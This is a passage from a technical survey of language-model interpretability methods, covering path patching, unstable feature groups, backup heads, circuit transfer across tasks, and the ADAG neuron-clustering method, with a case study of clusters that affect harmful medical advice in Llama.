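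The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads on few-shot accuracy because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers to few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads by their attention patterns. Using different tasks for selection and testing reduces this advantage without removing it. In the Pythia models, many function-vector heads began as induction heads and changed during training, and none changed in the other direction.

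*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of induction head. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, and concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. In Llama-2-7B, removing either kind left the copying of English words intact because the other kind could still do it, so testing only English copying would not have revealed the difference. Removing token heads ruined the copying of random tokens, and removing concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Without its top 32 token heads, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

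Feucht and colleagues also moved head outputs from one translation prompt to another. The outputs of concept heads changed which word the model translated, while those of function-vector heads changed the language it answered in. But in both Llama models they studied, the top concept head was also the top function-vector head.

### How to detect different routes

Before merging members in an attribution graph, a researcher can start by listing each member's outgoing edges. In the first example, the direct feature has an edge of +2 to the logit and none to M, while the indirect feature has an edge of +4 to M and none to the logit. The "Digital" features in the acronym example pass this check.

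The list covers only the first step of each route, and it depends on the dictionary used to build the graph. Ameisen and colleagues measured an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 steps with a separate transcoder for each layer. In one graph, the cross-layer transcoder reduced a seven-step chain through "Copenhagen" features to features in the first layer. A member that appears to affect the output directly may therefore act through several layers of the original model.

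Experiments can test the routes themselves. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a direct link and a link through another component look identical if the researcher replaces a component's whole output, but path patching distinguishes them. Wang and colleagues carried it out on attention heads in three steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and save the heads' outputs.
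2. Run the original prompt again with the sending head at its altered value and all other heads frozen at their original values. Record the value that the receiving component would now take.
3. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to that value, and measure the change in the output.

Freezing the other heads blocks any route through them. But the outputs of the MLP layers can still change, so a path that this procedure treats as direct may pass through an MLP layer.

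Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the running sum. They write its output as

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

where x₀ to x₃ are copies of the same input, one for each path. Changing only x₃ tests the path through both layers. Each added layer doubles the number of paths, so a network with ten such layers has 1,024, and researchers usually have to test a proposed set.

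Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested how well specific paths explain the effect of two induction heads in a small model with two attention layers. In the standard account, a first-layer head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses that mark to decide where to attend. They scored explanations on a scale where 0 per cent is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads don't matter and 100 per cent is a perfect match. The heads were correctly labelled as induction heads, but the paths in the standard account scored only 28.2 per cent. Adding paths through other first-layer heads raised the score to 48.6 per cent.

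If the researcher already suspects a particular intermediate, it is simpler to remove one member at a time while holding that intermediate fixed. The intervention method of Ameisen and colleagues can do this for whole ranges of layers. It changes a feature's output over a chosen range and fixes the MLP outputs there, so features inside the range can't change in response. The "Analytics" features in the acronym example act mostly through later features in layer 13 and beyond, so their effect should shrink as the range extends over those layers, whereas a purely direct effect should not. Checking that one feature changes the next is weak evidence, because the method almost guarantees this when attention is frozen, so the effects further along are more informative.

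Holding something fixed can still give two different answers, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain. Suppose the logit is 4 on the original prompt and 0 on an altered one. Restoring only the intermediate in the altered run gives 1, and so does restoring everything except the intermediate. The total effect then splits into

4 = 1 (indirect) + 1 (direct) + 2 (interaction)

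A researcher who restores the intermediate in the altered run will attribute 1 of the 4 to it. If the researcher instead replaces it in the original run, the logit will fall from 4 to 1, and they will attribute 3 to it because this measurement includes the interaction.

The gap can be large in practice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both measurements. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the Mary and John task with unrelated names in the altered prompt, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. There is no interaction if the two effects add up in the later layers, so it is worth measuring in both directions before stating what share of an effect takes a given route.

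### When the route does not matter

Many claims about a group don't depend on its members' routes. To show that a model uses both the player's name and the word "sport" to answer "basketball", it is enough to show that removing either group has a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other group. The Michael Jordan supernode is adequate for that claim even if its members affect the answer through different routes. The label "features that promote 95" is also accurate for all the addition pathways, as long as readers don't take it as an explanation of how the model adds.

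Routes matter when a claim includes an intermediate step, or when someone wants to predict the effect of changing a route. In Niwa and colleagues' experiments, the route through the subject supplied 64 to 75 per cent of the two routes' combined gain for questions about who held an office, but only 20 to 46 per cent for questions about sports teams. If someone tried to stop a model from using the year by blocking only the route through the subject, they would remove most of the year's effect on the questions about offices but leave most of it on the questions about sports teams.

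## Members that matter on only some prompts

Some members of a group contribute on certain prompts and are silent on others. In the extreme case, the group is active on every prompt although no single member is. Suppose three features each add their activation to the logit of the same word, and a researcher tries three prompts:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
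| Prompt 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

A researcher who records only the total will see a contribution of 4 on every prompt. Removing feature A eliminates all of that contribution on the first prompt and none of it on the other two. Each feature contributes 1.33 on average, so a search that averages scores over prompts and discards everything below 1.5 would discard all three, even though each prompt gets its full 4 from one of them. The attribution graphs for the first two prompts would contain supernodes with no features in common. If both supernodes have the same label, readers will probably assume they are the same.

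This group meets the equal-effects condition because each unit of activation adds 1 to the logit, whichever feature it comes from. We can therefore predict the effect of a rise in the group's total activation, but not whether any member will be active on a fourth prompt, although a general label such as "say during" suggests that one will be.

### The "during" test

The table is an idealised version of the "during" test described earlier, in which Ameisen and colleagues found no feature active on all twelve prompts. The features also seemed to become less general as the cross-layer transcoder grew. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers trained transcoders with 300,000 to 30 million features.

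This is an example of feature splitting. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, so a dictionary with spare capacity can do better with, for example, one feature for "during" before a historical period and another for "during" before a meeting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a broad feature can be inactive on prompts that fit its label because more specific features cover them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that is inactive for New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features.

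Each narrow feature may represent something sensible, such as one kind of context in which "during" comes next. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that a smaller transcoder might produce features at a more useful level but would also capture less of the model's computation. They instead group the narrow features by hand, and warn that this makes it hard to study how well a mechanism generalises, because different members of a category may be active on different prompts. Someone who finds a "say during" supernode on two prompts has to compare its active members before concluding that the model used the same mechanism on both.

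The test is evidence about the dictionary's features, and only indirectly about the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku might have a single direction for "during" that the transcoder split into several features, or it might have many separate ways of producing the word. Neurons are better evidence on this point because they are parts of the model itself.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 prompts to find the important components and another 100 to check them. In Llama3-8B, the MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer at the final token. To rank the neurons in these layers, they replaced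 each neuron's activation with its value on a different problem and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce the right answers when the rest were held at their average activations.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped sufficiently with the prompts that fit the rule. This method matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation to a rule. On "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each raise the logit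 of 158 a little, and a different problem activates a different set of neurons. The researchers call this mechanism a bag of heuristics.

They tested this in two ways. First they set all the neurons for one rule to zero and compared 100 prompts that fit the rule with 100 that did not. On average, accuracy fell further on the prompts that fit. But the loss averaged only 29 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 95 per cent, partly because neurons do not always fire when their rule applies and partly because neurons for other rules still supported the answer. In the second test they worked out which rules applied to a given prompt and removed neurons for those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 applicable neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero.

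A group labelled "arithmetic neurons" would hide all this. Although the neurons do different things, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, a 2026 follow-up, describes how removing the whole set ruins a model's arithmetic while sparing many of its other abilities. Even which neurons are important depends on the operation. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

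### Components that several tasks share

Membership can also be fairly stable across tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the task with Mary and John to one in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads in GPT-2 Medium that mattered most for either task, 25 (78 per cent) mattered for both. The overlap with two other tasks, completing a range of years and naming capital cities, was only 17 to 25 per cent.

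Three of the seven unshared heads were inhibition heads. In the task with Mary and John, they stop later heads from attending to the repeated name. In the colour task, they are also active but spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. Replacing their output with output from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1 to 3 per cent, so they slightly harm performance on the colour task. These heads seem to do the same job in both tasks, unlike the heads described earlier that change sign between tasks. They probably harm the colour task because they receive a poor signal about what to inhibit.

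To check this, Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent, and the model made no new mistakes. They used the right answer to choose where the heads attended, so the experiment shows what the heads can contribute when they get a good signal about where to attend. GPT-2 Medium does not give them that signal on this task.

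The overlap was quite different in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet five of the top heads for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 XL played the same role in the colour task, four as name movers and one as a negative mover, without ranking among its top ten. So a group defined by role can keep the same members across tasks even when a group defined by importance does not.

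*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that an average of 73 per cent of the heads that represent a task, such as giving antonyms, are the same whether the prompt contains an instruction or a list of examples.

A member that appears on every prompt may still respond to different signals on different prompts. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt in the Mary and John task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the right name comes first or second. Head 9.9, one of the three name movers, is important in both clusters, but different signals direct its attention in each. When the right name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attends to that mark.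 When the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by the sentence's wording instead of the order of the names.

### Backup heads

The members that matter can change even when the prompt stays the same. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated their search for name movers in the damaged model and found other heads that now wrote the right name directly to the output. They selected the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. In the undamaged model, four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two others attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the repeated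 name, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses.

Suppose a main head adds 3 to a logit, while a backup head adds nothing as long as the main head is present and 2.8 when it is missing. The two heads' importance then depends on the measurement:

| Measurement | Main head | Backup head |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | +3 | 0 |
| Change when removed alone | −0.2 | 0 |
| Change when removed after the other | −3 | −2.8 |

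Measured by direct contribution, the group has one member. If the researcher removes heads one at a time and ignores effects smaller than 0.5, the group has none. If the researcher removes each head when the other is already gone, the group has two members of nearly equal importance. Whether the backup head belongs to the group therefore depends on what else has been removed.

Wang and colleagues built this into a criterion that they call completeness. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the proposed circuit. The circuit is complete if, for every set of components K within it,

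|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small. A circuit that omits the backup heads fails when K is the set of name movers, because the circuit can no longer do the task and the full model can. Checking every K is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues searched for subsets that would make the mismatch as large as possible, they found some with a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. Their circuit already included the eight backup heads, so something else in the model must also be able to compensate.

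"Interpretability in the Wild" suggests that backup heads may arise from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. If so, the backups might also become active on ordinary prompts where the name movers fail, but the removal experiment cannot show whether they do.

### Measuring changes in membership

A simple measure of a member's stability is the frequency with which it is active:

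fᵢ = (number of prompts on which member i is active) / (number of prompts)

Each feature's frequency is useful to report alongside the group's coverage, which is the share of prompts on which at least one member is active. In the first table, each feature has a frequency of one third and the group has a coverage of 1. In the "during" test, every feature had a frequency below 1.

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, applied a frequency measure to whole models. For thousands of short Wikipedia passages, they selected the connections that seemed to matter most to the next-token prediction, judging by the size of the vector each one carries. When they kept about a thousandth of the connections, enough to recover the most likely token, the most frequent 20 per cent of components in one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model accounted for 80 per cent of the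 connections kept. The distribution flattened as they kept more connections, which suggests that strong contributors are more stable across prompts than weak ones. But some flattening is inevitable, since a larger selection has to draw on more components.

A second measure compares the members that are active on two prompts. If M(p) is the set active on prompt p, the overlap is

J(p, q) = |M(p) ∩ M(q)| / |M(p) ∪ M(q)|

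This is the Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. It is 0 for every pair of prompts in the first table.

Overlap between unrelated tasks is a more demanding baseline than chance. Two random selections of 5 per cent of a network's connections would have a Jaccard index of about 0.03, so almost any real result will look high by comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, with one common scoring method, the circuits for any two tasks in Gemma-2 models had an overlap of between 0.62 and 1.00, and those for Boolean logic and the Mary and John task were identical. With another method, the overlap was about 0.38 and fell almost to zero under a setting that made the circuits smaller. An overlap of 0.7 between two prompts of the same task therefore means little if unrelated tasks score as high by the same method.

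The choice of unit also matters. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most circuit studies keep all the outgoing connections of the components they select, including those the search did not pick. Two circuits can then perform equally well in a test even though the search found different connections for each.

The third measure is the spread of each member's contribution across prompts. If cᵢ is the contribution of member i and S is the total, then

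Var(S) = Σ Var(cᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(cᵢ, cⱼ)

where the second sum runs over pairs of members. In the first table, each feature has a variance of 3.56. If the features varied independently, the total would have a variance of 10.67, but its actual variance is zero, because whenever one feature is silent another takes its place. A total that is much steadier than its members would suggest can be a sign that they belong together. It can also be an effect of how the researcher chose the prompts. If the model says "during" on all of them, then something must have raised the logit of "during" on all of them, whether or not the contributors have anything else in common.

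### One variable or several rules

A group that stays active while its members change has two possible interpretations. The group may be a real higher-level variable, with members that are interchangeable ways of setting it. Later components might then respond to "about to say during" whichever members set it, just as a thermostat responds to the temperature of a room whichever radiator supplied the heat. Alternatively, the model may have several separate rules that happen to produce the same word, and the researcher has put the ones that came up under one label.

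Both interpretations fit the prompts used to build the group, but they imply different results on new prompts. If the group is a real variable, some member should be active on nearly every new prompt where the label applies, and later components should respond to the total in the same way no matter which member supplies it. If the members are separate rules, the group will cover only new prompts that fall under a rule the researcher has already found, and the members may affect other parts of the model differently.

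Coverage of the original prompts cannot decide between these, because a researcher who adds whichever feature is active on each prompt gets full coverage automatically. Suppose a model has 50 separate rules for saying "during", all equally common, and one of them applies to each prompt. Twelve random prompts will reveal about 11 of the rules. The resulting group covers all twelve prompts but only about 22 per cent of new ones:

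1 − (49/50)¹² ≈ 0.22

With three rules, the same calculation gives over 99 per cent. Poor coverage of new prompts is therefore good evidence against a single variable, but a single variable and a small number of separate rules would both produce good coverage. To tell the two apart, the researcher has to look at how later components respond.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about new prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao wrote several variants of each of four tasks, for example with two or three people in the story about Mary and John, and found a circuit for each variant in up to three models. They tested whether the circuit for one variant could account for the model's behaviour on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, each circuit worked on the other variant in 43, only one of the circuits did in 86, and neither did in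 7.

Some of the failures were large. In one task, the model is told which object is in which box and has to name the contents of one box. The circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But in a task about continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions, so separate rules are not universal. The many one-way transfers are ambiguous, because one variant might use everything the other uses and something extra, or the two might use different mechanisms that partly overlap.

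Overlap is also a limited guide to whether circuits transfer. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. Even the pairs that transferred in neither direction overlapped far more than they would by chance.

Rai and colleagues also showed that separate mechanisms can easily be mistaken for one. They mixed addition problems with the questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as high as the circuits found for each task alone. Yet the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one found for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit was mostly a union of these two, and only 2 per cent of its connections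 were in neither.

Their proposed remedy is to cluster the prompts by which connections matter on each before looking for a circuit. This completely separated prompts from different tasks but was less reliable within a task. Of the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, the clusters' circuits clearly divided the two variants in four, compared with two for random clusters. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than a random split.

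The evidence on arithmetic is mixed. Nikankin and colleagues interpret the neurons they studied as many separate rules, which suggests that a model should make mistakes where too few rules apply. They compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that more neurons had an applicable rule on the problems it got wrong. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer's logit was slightly lower on those problems. This counts against the idea that mistakes happen because too few rules apply, though it is consistent with the finding that neurons often fail to fire when their rule applies.

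*Modular Arithmetic*, a 2025 follow-up, suggests that the rules may be parts of circuits for individual digits of the result. For example, a neuron that responds to results with a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 may be part of a circuit for the last digit, and one that responds to results between 200 and 290 may be part of a circuit for a higher digit. The evidence is a small set of plots of individual neurons, so this is a hypothesis. If it is right, "neurons for the last digit" could be a real variable even though each member looks like an isolated rule.

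A newer paper, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), gives this some support. It describes 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that earlier researchers identified as a mechanism for adding in base 10. The model uses this mechanism for ordinary sums and also for questions about hours, months and weekdays, though with fewer of the neurons. The reference lists contain 28 neurons for ordinary sums, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays.

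Both interpretations can be right about the same group, because whether a group is a proper cause depends on which effect is being explained. The "during" features may be separate rules that respond to different inputs and still all raise the logit of "during", which sums their contributions. "Features that raise the logit of during" is then an accurate label for the ones found so far, but it would mislead someone who wanted to stop the model from outputting the word. In the example with 50 rules, removing all 11 known features would work on each of the original twelve prompts but leave about 78 per cent of new ones unaffected.

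## Grouping features by their measured inputs and effects

Two features can respond to the same texts but have opposite effects on the output, or have the same effect but respond to different texts. Grouping features by only one of these properties will therefore merge some that should stay separate. The clustering method ADAG measures both properties and is designed to keep neurons with opposing effects in separate groups. Other automated methods use different information. Patel and colleagues have a language model group features using text descriptions, while *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares how features behave on specially written prompts.

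### Groups chosen by hand

Before developing ADAG, Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by hand in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They asked a chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states.

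This is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but they are only 9 per cent of the neurons found. The neurons within a group are also quite different. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and one of the four "say a capital" neurons can by itself switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions in the dataset.

Written descriptions of neurons are an unreliable basis for grouping them. On addition problems, one neuron contributes almost only when the sum ends in 7, but its description is about years in texts on US presidents. The researchers also excluded by hand 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many positions, and so seemed uninformative about any particular task. The paper concludes that researchers need a more principled way to cluster neurons.

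### What ADAG measures

ADAG first selects neurons by adding up the model's five highest logits and keeping each neuron whose contribution to this sum exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5 per cent of the total. This can exclude neurons that determine which of two answers the model gives. A neuron that raises the logit of "Austin" by 2 and lowers the logit of "Texas" by 2 changes the difference between them by 4, but contributes nothing to the sum.

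For each remaining neuron, ADAG calculates two lists of numbers on each prompt. If the neuron has activation a, xᵢ is the vector for input token i, and yⱼ is the logit of candidate answer j, the entries are

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to answer j = a × ∂yⱼ/∂a

The first list estimates how much of the neuron's activation came from each input token, and the second estimates how much the neuron added to each candidate's logit. As in an attribution graph, the calculation freezes attention patterns and other nonlinear steps, so it leaves out any effect the neuron has on where a later head attends.

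Arora and colleagues argue that the evidence researchers usually use to group features by hand, such as the texts that activate a feature most, misses effects over longer distances. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. For more than half of the next tokens in a set of web texts, the first-layer neuron that contributed most was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction.

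ADAG's two lists still leave out some differences between neurons. The output contribution includes effects that pass through later neurons, but it adds all the routes together. The direct and indirect features in the earlier example each raised the logit by 2, so they would have the same output contribution. If the same input tokens also drove both, ADAG would treat them as identical. ADAG estimates the connections between neurons, but it uses them to draw the diagram, not to form the clusters.

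The input attribution leaves out the token that marks the beginning of the text. In later layers, most of the attribution goes to that token, so the comparison of late neurons' inputs uses only the remainder.

### From two profiles to one similarity

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input attributions and, separately, of their output contributions. For two lists u and v, this is

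cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

It is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. ADAG sets negative similarities to zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean. If A is the input similarity and C is the output similarity after this step, the result is

H = 2AC / (A + C)

and H is zero if either A or C is zero. The table compares this with an ordinary average for four pairs of neurons.

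| Pair | Input similarity | Output similarity | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar inputs, similar outputs | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Similar inputs, nearly unrelated outputs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Similar inputs, opposite outputs | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Opposite inputs, opposite outputs | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.85 | 0 |

The third pair could be two neurons that respond to "Dallas", one by promoting "Austin" and the other by suppressing it. Their output similarity of −0.8 becomes zero, so H = 2 × 0.9 × 0 / 0.9 = 0. An ordinary mean would give a similarity of 0.05. The clustering step can't use negative similarities. Rescaling the ordinary mean from the range −1 to 1 onto the range 0 to 1 would remove them, but it would give this opposing pair a moderately high similarity of 0.525.

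Comparing outputs as well as inputs is essential for catching such pairs. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, build supernodes using only the contexts in which features are active. They represent each feature as a distribution over the tokens that activate it most strongly, weighted by activation, and measure how far one feature's distribution would have to move to match another's. Two features that are equally active on the same tokens have a distance of zero, even if one promotes the answer and the other suppresses it.

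Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the numbers in each list, so a neuron that contributes 3 to an answer can count as identical to one that contributes 0.03. The members of a cluster that satisfies ADAG perfectly therefore have proportional contributions. Their total activation would act as a single cause if they also had equal effects per unit of activation, but ADAG doesn't guarantee this.

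ADAG then averages H over the prompts on which it selected both neurons. If it never selected both on the same prompt, their similarity is zero. This makes ADAG less likely to merge neurons that matter on different prompts, like the "during" features, although two such neurons can still end up in one cluster if both resemble a third.

The average also hides differences between prompts. Suppose two neurons have a similarity of 0.9 on nine prompts and opposite output effects on a tenth. ADAG sets negative values to zero before averaging, so it treats strong opposition on the tenth prompt the same as no relation. The average is then 0.81, and ADAG will probably merge the two neurons. A pair that appears together on only one prompt can also get a high score.

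The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix containing each neuron's total similarity to the others, the algorithm calculates

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix. The k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides the neurons into k clusters according to these coordinates. The researcher chooses k.

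### How well it separates opposing neurons

Arora and colleagues compared ADAG with other methods on the state capitals questions. Their main measure is the percentage of pairs within a cluster whose output contributions have opposite signs on every output. They also measured variation in cluster size as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The last three methods in the table use the two profiles joined end to end.

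| Method | Opposing pairs (16 clusters) | Opposing pairs (64 clusters) | Size variation (16) | Size variation (64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| ADAG with a rescaled ordinary mean | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| ADAG without dividing by total similarity | 1.3% | 11.7% | 1.91 | 3.05 |
| k-means | 14.4% | 10.3% | 2.97 | 4.16 |
| Ward clustering | 14.6% | 12.4% | 3.28 | 5.18 |
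| Ordinary spectral clustering | 20.2% | 22.5% | 3.81 | 7.12 |

The sizes help to explain the poor results at the bottom of the table. With 16 clusters, a size variation of 3.81 is possible only if one cluster holds more than 90 per cent of the neurons. Ordinary spectral clustering therefore hardly divided the neurons at all, and its figures of 20 to 23 per cent are probably close to the rate among randomly chosen pairs. ADAG's 0.1 per cent is a large improvement on that rate. The harmonic mean alone does not achieve this. Without the division by total similarity, the clusters are again very uneven, and 11.7 per cent of pairs are opposed when there are 64 clusters.

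This is partly a check that the algorithm does what its designers intended, because they scored the clusters using the same output contributions that they used to form them. The measure is also lenient. Suppose two neurons make these contributions to five candidates, with the right answer first:

- Neuron 1: +3, +2, +2, +2, +2
- Neuron 2: −1, +2, +2, +2, +2

The two features have opposite effects on the right answer, but the measure doesn't treat them as opposing because they agree on the other four candidates. Their output similarity is 13 / (5 × √17), or 0.63. With an input similarity of 0.9, H is 0.74, so ADAG could easily put them in the same cluster. A reader would still need the signed contributions to "Austin" to know whether a cluster's members all promote it.

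Another score, the silhouette score, compares each neuron's similarity to its own cluster with its similarity to the nearest other cluster, on a scale from −1 to 1. ADAG scored 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64. These low scores mean that many neurons were nearly as similar to a neighbouring cluster as to their own.

### Removing clusters on the capitals questions

Steering is a more independent test. Arora and colleagues divided the neurons for the capitals questions into 64 clusters and set the activations in one cluster at a time to zero. On the question about Dallas, the model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent, and the effects of removing two of the clusters fit their labels. Removing a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4 per cent. Removing one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma"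 to 22.1 per cent.

Removing an inhibitory cluster, labelled "not southern capitals", raised the probability of "Austin" to 98.4 per cent. The change is small, partly because the probability was already high, but it is in the expected direction. Grouping these neurons with ones that promote "Austin" would have hidden this effect. Of the 25 clusters tested on this question, 21 changed the probability of "Austin" by less than two percentage points.

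The same clusters had less consistent effects on two other questions, whose answers are "Sacramento" and "Atlanta". The table shows the probability of the right answer after removing a cluster. As a rough baseline, the first row shows the median over all the clusters tested on each question.

| Cluster removed | "Austin" | "Sacramento" | "Atlanta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median over clusters | 96.5% | 93.6% | 31.0% |
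| "State name bias" | 94.1% | 74.2% | 43.6% |
| "Not direct capital answers" | 95.3% | 94.1% | 15.9% |
| "Not southern capitals" | 98.4% | – | 26.6% |

Removing "state name bias" seems to help the model answer "Atlanta" but makes it much less likely to answer "Sacramento". Removing "not southern capitals" seems to lower the probability of "Atlanta", even though Atlanta is a southern capital. This is likely because the candidate answers compete for probability. According to its longer description, the cluster suppresses the names of southern states as well as their capitals. Removing it could therefore raise the logits of both "Georgia" and "Atlanta" but raise "Georgia" more. The probability of "Georgia" was fairly high after the removal, at 72.3 per cent. The cluster's label omits its effect on state names, which matters most on this question.

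### Clusters behind harmful medical advice

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a request about medication that sometimes leads the same Llama model to give dangerous advice. They used more than 150 rewordings of the request, which produce harmful advice at rates from 0 to 88.5 per cent. They divided the neurons into 20 clusters and correlated each cluster's contribution with the rate of harmful advice across the rewordings. They then removed or doubled each cluster on the original request, generated 50 responses each time, and had another language model judge whether the advice was harmful.

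Without steering, 28 per cent of the responses were harmful. Two clusters had large effects in opposite directions. Removing the cluster labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88 per cent, and doubling it lowered the rate to 20 per cent. Removing a cluster that responds to a particular word in the request lowered the rate to 12 per cent, and doubling it raised the rate to 90 per cent. The clusters' correlations with harmful advice were −0.70 and +0.71 respectively, which agrees with the steering results.

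For several others they do not:

| Cluster label | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful when removed | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medication safety deflection" | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| "Urgent medication reminders" | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| "Unsafe pill advice framing" | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |
| "Advice safety refusal" | +0.74 | 46% | 42% |

Two clusters had the opposite effect from what one would expect given their labels and correlations. Removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and doubling it seemed to increase such advice. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful advice. Arora and colleagues suggest that "urgent medication reminders" is actually involved in following instructions in general, because it acts mainly on the last token before the response. "Advice safety refusal" has the strongest correlation of all 20 clusters,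 but removing it and doubling it had almost the same effect.

Over the full set, the sign of the correlation correctly predicts whether doubling a cluster produces more harmful advice than removing it in 11 of 20 cases, which is about chance. In some of the other nine cases, the difference between doubling and removing is too small to mean much, since a rate based on 50 responses has a standard error of about six percentage points. But in three of the nine, the difference is larger than 25 points.

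These disagreements could arise even if each cluster contains only similar neurons. The rewordings change many clusters at once, so a cluster can correlate with harmful advice without causing it. Also, ADAG measures contributions to the first token of the response, but the harmful advice may come several sentences later. A cluster that makes the model begin with a cautious phrase might not make the rest of the response safer.

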